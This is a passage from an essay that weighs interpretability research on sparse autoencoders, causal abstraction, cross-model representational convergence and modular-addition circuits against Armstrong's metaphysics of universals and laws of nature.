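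In real text some features are much rarer than others. When the researchers varied how common the directions were, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of them and the other three SAEs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. All four SAEs shared this bias towards common features, so comparing them would not have revealed the directions they all missed.

### Finding features where there should be none

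Korznikov and colleagues also tested handicapped SAEs. In one version, they fixed the directions for rebuilding activations at random values and let the SAE learn only when to use them. If the usual tests of SAE quality detect real features, such an SAE should do badly on them. On Gemma 2 2B, it did as well as a normal SAE at a task in which a single latent must identify a property of a text. The properties included the text's language, so a latent that distinguishes French well from other languages may not reflect anything the SAE learned about the model's directions. With tens of thousands of latents, some are likely to line up with French by chance.

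Other tests did show a difference. One measures whether changing a few latents can make a model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The SAE with fixed random directions scored about 0.6, compared with 0.73 for a normal one. The handicapped SAEs that matched normal ones most closely had directions that could move during training, as long as their similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. This handicap is weaker than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a newly learned direction, which is enough to carry a lot of information. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

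A more drastic check is to train a normal SAE on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They had a language model describe what each latent responded to, then tested how well the description predicted the latent's activity. In the larger models, the scores for random networks were often close to those for trained ones.

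The latents were responding to structure in the text itself. Even a random network gives the word "dog" the same starting numbers each time, and later layers preserve some of that regularity. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell almost to chance. A "dog" latent in a random network therefore tracks a real property of the input, and it is an artefact only if someone offers it as evidence of what the model learned.

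The latents from random and trained networks also differed in ways that the scores did not capture. Those from random networks mostly responded to one word or a handful of words at every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as we would expect if the model was forming more abstract representations. Changing the seed also helps to distinguish the two cases. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, the descriptions could still score well, but few of the latents reappeared from one seed to the next. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that an SAE for a random version of Pythia 70M was slightly similar to one for the trained version, and that two SAEs for the trained version were more similar to each other.

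### Methods that can find anything

Interpretability researchers faced the problem of expressive power with probes before SAEs became popular, since a flexible enough probe can learn even random labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed using such labels as a control task, in which words are assigned to groups at random, so that "dog" might be in group 1 and "run" in group 2. A probe that succeeds at this must have memorised the groups, because the model can't have organised its activations around labels invented afterwards. Suppose a complex probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the arbitrary labels, while a simple one scores 94% and 60%. The simple probe is better evidence about the model despite its slightly lower accuracy on parts of speech, because it is much worse at memorising arbitrary labels.

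Many researchers hoped to avoid this problem by intervening on models. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm that a network might be running and look for the parts of its activations that play the role of the algorithm's variables. One test sentence is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Researchers take the part of the activation that supposedly holds this variable, replace it with the corresponding part from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, and check whether the model now continues with "Kristi".

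The relevant part need not be a particular set of neurons, so researchers first apply a function, called an alignment map, that rearranges the activation into separate variables. They usually require the map to be linear, which in practice means rotating or reflecting the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, on five assumptions:

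- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, suitably arranged, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gets the task right.

Roughly, this works because each input produces a different activation. An unrestricted map can therefore carry out the whole algorithm itself by acting as a lookup table. It assigns each activation whatever values the algorithm requires and, after those values are altered, converts them back into an activation that gives the required output.

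The experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a sufficiently complex map to align the name-order algorithm almost perfectly with Pythia models that had random weights. Linear maps did well only once the model had learned the task, which suggests that linear maps are better at detecting what is in the network. The researchers share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Requiring linear maps assumes that models store information linearly, which is part of what the researchers want to find out.

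One result does suggest that testing a map on new names can detect this sort of overfitting, since memorising the old names doesn't help with new ones. The complex map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data.

Even without such flexible maps, many explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two three-neuron hidden layers to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that could do the whole task alone. On average, each circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logical operations.

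They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both algorithms aligned perfectly with the network under intervention, and there were 159 such alignments. Larger networks had more explanations, although training on several tasks at once reduced the number.

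These networks are very different from a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might shrink at scale, but they insist that someone would have to show this. Their tests may also have been too easy to pass. A circuit that can do the task by itself may not be the one the network relies on when all its parts are working. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify leaving out the other parts, which might eliminate many of the 85. Alternatively, an instrumentalist could accept all the explanations that prove useful.

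### Does variation show that features are unreal?

These findings might seem to support a simple argument against features:

1. Different methods, or different runs of one method, report different features in the same model.
2. If a feature were really in the model, every good method would report it.
3. Therefore, the features they report are not really in the model.

The reports differ for many latents, but not for all. About half of the latents in the GPT-2 study reappeared almost every time, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Some of the differences may be like that between **a** and **c**, where two SAEs describe the same plane with different axes. Such reports conflict only if we take them to be about directions rather than subspaces.

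A good method can miss a real feature. A small SAE leaves things out for lack of room, and all the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed most of the rare directions that were certainly there. Still, if equally good runs of a method usually fail to find a feature, finding it once is probably weak evidence that it is in the model. Seeing a latent in one SAE is therefore not enough to tell whether it belongs to the model.

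A feature's repeated appearance does not prove that it is real, either. Repeating a method with new seeds removes the influence of the random start but not the method's other biases. If the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" latents, it favours them whatever the seed, so they could appear in every run. SAEs that share a seed may agree only because they share it. In the GPT-2 study, standard SAEs were much more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstructed the activations less accurately, so their stability does not show that they were closer to the truth.

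A defender of the second premise therefore needs to show that methods with different biases find the same feature, and that the feature is absent where it should be. For French, that might mean showing that a simple probe and several SAE designs all pick out the same small subspace, and that nothing equivalent appears in an untrained copy of the model. The comparison with the untrained copy would need care, because French and English mostly use different words and a random network can preserve differences between words. Even an untrained model might therefore have latents that respond to French vocabulary. Deng and colleagues' finding that the French latent responds to context as well as vocabulary is stronger evidence, though they did not check whether an untrained model's latents would do the same.

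## The same feature in different models

The third premise of the argument about features is that what a feature's instances share also recurs in other models. It is hard to say what this would mean, even for two models that behave identically.

Suppose one layer of model A has activations of only two numbers, and A stores "French" along the direction (1, 0). A French word produces (3, 1), which scores 3 along that direction, and an English word produces (0, 2), which scores 0. A neuron in the next layer has weights of 2 and −1, so it receives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 from the French word and −2 from the English one.

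Model B is a copy of A in which we have rotated this layer by about 53 degrees. The direction (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the French word now produces (1, 3). Its score along the new direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, as before. We also rotate the next layer's weights, which become 2 and 1, so the neuron still receives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Everything after this point, including the output, is the same as in A. But this layer's activations differ between the two models on every input, except when both numbers are zero. If we use A's French direction, (1, 0), in B, the French word scores only 1 instead of 3.

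Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that when a model's next step is a weighted sum, we can apply any invertible transformation to the activations, not just a rotation, and cancel it in the weights. In model C, for example, the first number in each activation is twice what it is in A, and the weight on it is half as large.

| Model | French word | English word | Next layer's weights | Neuron receives (French, English) | Distance between the words |
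|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | 2, −1 | 5, −2 | 3.2 |
| B (rotated) | (1, 3) | (−1.6, 1.2) | 2, 1 | 5, −2 | 3.2 |
| C (stretched) | (6, 1) | (0, 2) | 1, −1 | 5, −2 | 6.1 |

Applying a function such as ReLU to the layer first leaves much less freedom, because ReLU acts on each number separately and so its result depends on the choice of axes.

The French states of all three models play the same role because they have the same effects on later layers. A and B also have the same pattern of relations, because rotation preserves the distances and angles between activations. C does not have that pattern, and can even differ from A in which words are closest together. If a third word produces (3, 5) in A, it is 4 units from the French word, farther than the English word is. In C the third word is still 4 units from the French word, but the English word is 6.1 units away. A nominalist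 can describe all of this as resemblance, which is closer between A and B than between A and C, but a realist has to say which of these similarities, if any, is an identity.

### One role, many realisers

Philosophers say that a role is multiply realised when different physical states can fill it. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) use the example of chess, which people can play on a board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. A piece is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move, not because of any physical property. Many philosophers think that beliefs and memories can be multiply realised too, and could exist in a machine as well as in a brain.

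Armstrong did not discuss cases like models A and B, but his theory makes it hard to find a universal in them. If we describe what the models share as a state of the layer, we get "lying along (1, 0) in a model like A, or along (0.6, 0.8) in a model like B, or …", with another entry for every possible rotation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can't identify a psychological kind with a "wildly disjunctive" physical kind, and concluded that psychology has kinds of its own. Armstrong's identity test also excludes the disjunction. But if he rejected Fodor's additional kinds too, the French role would have to be one of his second-class properties. The same problem arises when different hardware stores the same number, but here it would remain even if A and B ran on identical chips.

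A realist could reply that this list is much less miscellaneous than "has charge C or mass M", since a single rule, rotation, generates every entry from any other. That is a good reason to think the entries have something in common, but the common element is how each direction relates to the model's other activations and weights. The reply therefore works only if a pattern of relations can be a universal.

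Even if there is no such universal, a finding about A may still help someone who studies B. McGrath and Russin point out that multiple realisation does not make physical details irrelevant. Someone working out the rules of chess by watching a game would learn a lot from seeing that the front-row pieces all had the same size and shape, even though pawns can look different in another set.

### Patterns of relations

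Armstrong's structural universals seem to provide what the realist needs. We can treat all of A's activations as one large particular and all of B's as another. The distances between activations are the same in both, so the two particulars have the same shape, like two copies of a triangle facing different ways.

This preserves strict identity but changes what has the shared property. The shape belongs to the whole collection of activations, and a single French activation has a place in it only because of its distances from activations on other inputs. The first premise, however, was about something that each instance of a feature has. The proposal also excludes C, even though C does everything that A does. Finally, Armstrong's formula for a structural property, P-R-Q, requires the parts to have their own properties, P and Q, and to stand in the relation R, but A's and B's activations match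 only in their relations.

Some structuralists would drop that requirement. Structural realism is the view that science discovers structures that exist independently in nature. In its "eliminative" form, only the structures exist, and the things in them are mere nodes. Culcu (2025) explains in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* that John Worrall defended structural realism in 1989 in response to a worry about the history of science. Successful theories have often posited things that scientists later abandoned, so it is risky to believe in what current theories posit. Worrall answered that the mathematical structure tends to survive. For example, Newton treated gravity as a force and general relativity does not, but the two theories give nearly the same predictions where gravity is weak.

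On this view, "the French feature" could be a node in a pattern that many models have, and it would be a mistake to ask what the node is like in itself. This fits A and B well. But unless we restrict which relations count, any two collections of the same size share a structure, because we can pair off their members and define relations on one that copy any relations on the other. Interpretability faces a similar problem, since Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with a network that does the task. A claim that two models share a structure is therefore informative only if it specifies the relations, such as exact distances, the order of the distances, or which inputs are nearest to one another.

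### Three claims about convergence

B and C match A because we built them from it. Whether separately trained models match is an empirical question. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form in different models. It reported similar edge and curve detectors in several image classifiers, but acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. There may also be only a few efficient ways to detect an edge, so finding the same edge detectors in different models would be weak evidence that they also share features for dogs or French.

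Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed more broadly, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that models are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways, even though the vision models are trained only on images and the language models only on text.

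The name "Platonic" is misleading in a discussion of Armstrong. In debates about universals, Platonists think universals can exist without instances, and Aristotelians such as Armstrong think they cannot. Huh and colleagues use the name to compare the endpoint of convergence to Plato's ideal reality. A later paper calls its own hypothesis "Aristotelian" because it concerns relations between individual inputs, and Aristotle discussed relations in his *Categories*. The experiments in both papers compare activations in actual models, so neither result is evidence for or against uninstantiated universals.

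Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a mathematical account of when concepts must match. Two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. (These are not the latents of an SAE.) A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
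- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no further information about a chunk far away.

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Anything that can be learned from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone must be in Bob's latent, because otherwise X₁ and X₂ would still be informative about each other given his latent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of his only if X₁ alone determines hers. The same is true of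 X₂. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

To apply this to French, suppose someone picks a language at random and then two unrelated Wikipedia articles written in it. We can identify the language from either article, and once we know it, we can learn little about one article from the other. Language is then roughly a natural latent. But if X₁ and X₂ are two halves of the same article, they also share a topic, so language alone does not satisfy mediation. Whether French is natural in this sense depends on how we divide up the world, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the division. Some divisions have no natural latent.

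The theorem guarantees only that the same information is available. Bob can encode it however he likes, as A, B and C do with French. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often come to represent natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that satisfy mediation. This conjecture about trained networks is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

### Do models really converge?

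Most tests of convergence use images with captions. For each image, neighbour overlap finds the ten images with the closest activations in a vision model, and the ten captions closest to that image's caption in a language model. The score is the fraction of the ten that match, so four matches give 0.4. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the whole pattern of similarities among all the inputs at once. Rotation does not affect either score, so A and B would get a perfect score on both.

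Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons large models can look more alike than they are. Wider models have longer activation vectors, which raises CKA even between unrelated sets of random numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so models with more layers have more chances to match by luck.

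To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had the wrong one, recalculated the best match, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and counted only the part of the real score above it. If *s* is the real score, *c* is the threshold and 1 is the highest possible score, the calibrated score is (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or zero if *s* is below *c*.

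They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near one another, which they call the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, but found little evidence of convergence on an overall geometry. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not hold.

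Shi and colleagues replied in October that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. They showed that the threshold for a best match depends on the layers with the highest chance score, and these can become more extreme as models grow. If a small model has a raw score of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large one has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.25, their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.07, so calibration reverses their order. The table gives the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, averaged over the vision models.

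| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared a layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the last, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. Two of the families had only three model sizes, too few to establish a trend. Still, Gröger and colleagues' result no longer looks like good evidence against global convergence.

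The trend in neighbour overlap isn't robust either. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing activations. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step, the trends for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models reversed for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. It is well established that models match better than chance, but whether they match better as they grow seems to depend on choices of method that nobody has strong reasons to make either way.

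### How fine is the match?

The usual test set has 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so an input's ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the set. With so few inputs, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car in both models only because the set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

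Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million. The overlap between images and text among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the set instead, the overlap between images and text remained stable. So the local neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues describe are fairly coarse categories.

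The researchers used Google's Gemini model to generate captions of up to 500 words for a set of labelled photographs. Longer captions improved the match with the vision model, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, and the match remained well below that between two vision models. The detail missing from short captions therefore explains only part of the difference.

Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but think that part of the fall comes from the change of scale, since ten neighbours cover a smaller region when there are more inputs. When they increased the set from 256 images to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With the same increase, the overlap hardly changed between copies of one small language model, Pythia 410M, trained from different random starts. Separate training therefore does not by itself destroy the fine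 structure, which matters for the third premise. Two models of the same design can keep it, even though the seed studies found that two SAEs trained on a single model often learn different latents.

The distances themselves match less well than the neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that earlier studies confused two questions: whether the match is local or global, and whether it concerns relations or exact distances. To measure global similarity without using exact distances, they linked all the inputs into a tree with the shortest total length for each model, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. Across the 204 pairs of models, this count correlated with neighbour overlap at 0.968, so they concluded that relations converge globally too.

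That conclusion is doubtful, because such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two trees shared joined nearest neighbours, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure.

You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links whose distances differed between the models. On a strict setting, only 5.8% of the local score and 5.5% of the global score remained. Those figures are less bad than they sound, because on that setting a 1% difference in distance removes nearly two-thirds of a link's weight. It matters more that the tendency for larger models to match better also weakened as the requirement became stricter.

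Shi and colleagues, who call their own proposal the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, arrange the tests by strength. Two models with the same distances must have the same order of distances, and two with the same order must have the same neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold in either case. Studies can therefore disagree about whether "representations converge" while describing the same models correctly. The third premise is ambiguous in the same way. Strict identity would need one of the stronger kinds of match, for which there is less evidence.

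The differences that training allows between networks may also depend on details that have nothing to do with the world. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it using only weighted sums. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs trained at each sample size met their standard for matching neighbours or distances. When they added a penalty on large weights, the pairs matched reliably from about 4,000 examples. The penalty rules out stretches like C's but permits rotations like B's. Larger image classifiers followed the theory less closely, and their neighbours sometimes matched without any penalty.

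### Shared attributes

All these measures compare whole activations, so none of them shows that a particular feature recurs. Two models could group French texts together without either having a direction that represents French.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, come closer to the third premise. They propose that an input has a small set of attributes, which are the same whichever model processes it, and that each model stores them along its own directions. In slightly simplified notation, a model's representation of an input x is h(x) = D(z(x) ⊙ m(x)) + noise. z(x) is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes x has, m(x) lists how strongly the model represents each one, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and D contains the model's directions. The French word has the same z and m in A and B, but D differs.

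This would explain why neighbours match better than distances. Two inputs that share many attributes will be close together in any good model, but exactly how close depends on m and D. To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs on various models and compared the SAEs' outputs instead of the original activations, which often improved the match between models. They also found that language models and text-embedding models matched better on common words than on rare ones, as we would expect if models have noisier representations of what they have rarely seen.

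If they are right, the same attribute recurs across models but not the same direction, and that may be all the third premise needs. But they compared which inputs had similar SAE outputs, not whether individual latents corresponded. Two SAEs could group inputs in much the same way while dividing the attributes up differently. The attributes in z also look more like properties of the input than states of a model, so their recurrence is little evidence of whether the networks' own states are identical.

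### A common cause

Even a perfect match between models would not show why they match. Vision and language models learn largely from photographs and text on the internet. People photographed things they found interesting, with cameras designed for human eyes, and described them in human languages. Perhaps the models are alike because they learned from the same source, as two students may give the same answer because they used the same textbook. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but these also come from instruments that people designed and chose where to point.

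Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) develop a related alternative in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. An organism's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. A network has something similar, which depends on its architecture, training data and objective. Bosch and colleagues propose that representations match where these constraints overlap, and that many differences between representations are systematic adaptations rather than errors that a better model would correct. For example, many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape.

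Koepke and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis well, since images and text match on broad categories but organise the details differently. But the hypothesis is compatible with a wide range of results, because Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal. Testing it properly would require specifying in advance which constraints two systems share and which representations should therefore match.

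One reply to the common-cause objection is that human data is an effect of the world. Photographs of cats look alike mainly because cats do, and cameras record cats that nobody has described. A match between an image model and a language model is harder to attribute to a shared source than a match between two language models, because images and text have such different forms. Even so, captions describe what people notice, so human interests could still explain which categories the models share. The best evidence would come from models whose data was collected with very different instruments and guided by very different interests. If their features still matched, the structure of the world would be the better explanation.

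Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that a match between models can't show what the models represent. They use a problem of Fodor's, in which a state responds to dogs but also to horses in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and never be mistaken. Finding a second model with the same responses would not settle which. Landau and Keren think we should look at what the state does for the model, including how later parts of the network use it and whether this helps the model succeed. They also distinguish the claim that models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data from the claim that they recover the structure of reality. The experiments bear on the first claim, but the second needs further argument.

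The third premise concerns only whether a feature recurs, not why, so it does not require the metaphysical claim. A French feature could appear in every model trained on ordinary web text because the models share data. The reason for the recurrence matters when researchers want to extend a finding to a model trained differently, such as one trained mainly on sensor readings. If the French feature recurs only because the models were trained on the same web text, its recurrence gives no reason to expect their other features to appear in the sensor-trained model.

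## Whether features explain generalisation

According to premise 4 of the argument about features, a feature's presence necessitates an effect in later layers or in the output. Premise 5 is that this link explains the model's success on new inputs. Ablation experiments like those of Deng and colleagues support the weaker claim that the French latents affected the output on the sentences tested.

### Cause, grounding and explanation

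When a researcher says that a model wrote French *because* its French feature was active, the simplest reading is that the feature's activity causally affected the output, so changing that activity would have changed what the model wrote. Researchers can test this directly by ablating the feature.

Philosophers also use "because" for grounding, where one fact makes another the case without causing it. In model A from the previous section, the French direction is (1, 0) and a French word produces the activation (3, 1). The French score is 3 because of that activation, but no process leads from one to the other, and nobody could change the score while leaving the activation alone. Some apparent explanations are only of this kind. In its final step, a language model scores each possible next word by how far the activation points along that word's direction. Saying that "oui" scored highest because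 the activation pointed towards "oui" describes what the high score consists in, but not how it arose.

Explaining success on new inputs takes more than a cause or a ground. The French state has to arise on untested French text and have the same effect there as on the tested text, and that effect has to be right for the task. An ablation on a hundred sentences shows the state's effect only on those sentences.

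### What could play the part of N?

The weights are the obvious candidate for a network's version of N, Armstrong's relation between universals. In model A, the next layer's weights of 2 and −1 turn the French word's activation into 5. Van Fraassen objected that nothing enforces a relation between universals, but a computer enforces a network's weights by carrying out the multiplication every time. The result follows by arithmetic from the weights and the whole activation.

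But the French score alone does not determine the result. Suppose another French word produces (3, 7), giving the neuron a total of −1, and the neuron applies ReLU, which turns that total into zero.

| Activation | French score | Neuron's output | Output after ablating French |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| (3, 7) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both words have the same French score, but ablation matters only for the first. A researcher who tested only words like the first would wrongly conclude that the French score always drives this neuron. In Armstrong's terms, the link is at best an oaken law, which holds if nothing interferes, and the researcher may not know what would interfere.

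This happens in all networks built from ReLUs. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, explains that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions. Within each region, the output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, but the weights change at the boundary. Beebee's point about limited necessity therefore has a literal counterpart in these networks, since a link that holds only in the region a researcher sampled would explain the test results just as well as one that holds everywhere.

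The link also holds only within one trained model. In model B, the same score along (1, 0) means something else, and the next layer has different weights. N was supposed to hold between universals wherever they have instances. A realist could define the universal as "scoring 3 along (1, 0) in a network with exactly these weights", but the resulting law would cover only copies of that network. Beebee had to imagine a date on which a law of nature might expire, but we know that further training could end this link. If an update changed the neuron's first weight from 2 to 0, for example, the French direction could stay the same and no longer affect the neuron.

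On Lewis's best-system account of the link, the feature belongs to the best short description of what the model does, whereas on a governing account it makes the outputs happen. Freeborn uses a standard measure of such descriptions, minimum description length. A hypothesis H compresses data D only if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), where L is the length in bits. That is, the hypothesis plus whatever it leaves unexplained must take fewer bits to write down than a list of the data.

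The best-system reading suits networks well. The weights already determine the outputs, so the feature does not also have to, and researchers still need a description much shorter than billions of weights. But a short description that fits the tested cases may not hold for others. Freeborn gives the example of an image classifier that relies on a background which happened to accompany the object in its training pictures. "This background means this object" summarises those pictures very well, but it fails when the background changes.

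### Adding numbers on a circle

The best case for premise 5 comes from modular addition. A network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number *p*. If *p* is 7, the answer to 3 + 5 is 1. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, had learned to do this. The method they found is now known as the "clock" algorithm.

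The network places the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle, one seventh of a turn apart. To add 3 and 5, it adds their angles, which gives eight sevenths of a turn, the same position as one seventh. For any two inputs *a* and *b*, it then scores each possible answer *c* as cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7).

| Possible answer to 3 + 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

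The answer 1 gets the highest score. Each answer has its own direction in the plane of the circle, and its score measures how far the activation points that way. For 3 + 5 the activation is (0.62, 0.78), which is the direction for 1. The direction for 2 is (−0.22, 0.97), so its score is 0.62 × (−0.22) + 0.78 × 0.97, or about 0.62.

Now suppose that 3 + 5 was not in the training data, but other sums with 3 and with 5 were, such as 3 + 1 and 2 + 5. A network that adds angles can get all of these right only if it assigns the correct angles to 3 and 5, and the same procedure then gives the right answer to 3 + 5. The cosine equals 1 only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 7, and exactly one of the seven possible answers meets that condition. The rule therefore covers all 49 pairs, whichever ones the network saw in training. A network that had memorised a table of sums would have no entry for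 3 + 5.

Freeborn repeated the experiment with *p* = 113, training a transformer on a random 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost 100%, which researchers call grokking. By then, its scores for possible answers had also become a combination of a few regular waves, as we would expect if they depended mainly on *a* + *b*. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that a network's complexity rises while it memorises and falls just as it starts to generalise. That fits the best-system reading, since one short rule would be replacing a long list of memorised answers.

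This is a real explanation of success on new inputs. It identifies a structure that the network shares with the task, because adding angles on a circle divided into seven is addition modulo 7. But the case is unusually favourable. The task has an exact rule and so few possible inputs that researchers can check them all, rather than infer how the network handles untested ones. They could not do this for French, because nobody can list every French sentence.

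### Do the networks share one algorithm?

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes other networks that add numbers by averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. This method needs only something like an absolute value, which ReLU layers compute easily, whereas the clock method has to multiply its inputs.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score, which for *p* = 7 is |cos(π(*a* − *b*)/7)| × cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7). The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and shrinks the scores of all the answers by the same proportion. For 3 + 5 it is 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.62 and the next-highest answers score 0.39. For 1 + 4 it is only 0.22, because 1 and 4 are nearly opposite each other on the circle and their average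 is near the centre. The right answer still has the highest score, but it is only 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the next-highest answers.

The 2024 paper also points out a gap in the earlier explanation. In one step of the pizza algorithm, a layer doubles an angle. The 2023 researchers confirmed this by recording the layer's output for every possible input, which was enough because there were finitely many inputs. They did not establish how the layer doubles the angle.

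The clock and the pizza could occur together in the same network, so it seemed doubtful that networks converge on one solution even for a task as simple as modular addition. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

Their argument depends on why networks use several circles at once. With *p* = 113 and one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the next number along scores 0.998, which is almost a tie. If the network adds the score from a second circle, on which each number is 40 steps further round than the one before, the right answer scores 2 and its neighbour only 0.39. But the number three places away still scores 1.91, because 3 × 40 is 120, which is only 7 more than a full turn of 113. A third or fourth circle would probably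 separate that number from the right answer too.

McCracken and colleagues prove that if the step sizes are random, the number of circles needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of *p*. In the networks they trained, with one to four layers and many values of *p*, the number of circles closely followed a logarithmic curve. The researchers compare the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle similarly narrows the answer to a rough group of numbers, and the groups overlap at the correct number.

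The abstract description explains why clock and pizza networks both succeed on pairs they have not seen, but it omits that a pizza network is much less decisive about 1 + 4 than about 3 + 5. So the best description depends on which behaviour we want to explain. This is a familiar worry about standards on Lewis's account of laws, but it is more serious for Armstrong, who would have to say which of the two levels contains the universals that N relates.

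### Testing a mechanism on unfamiliar inputs

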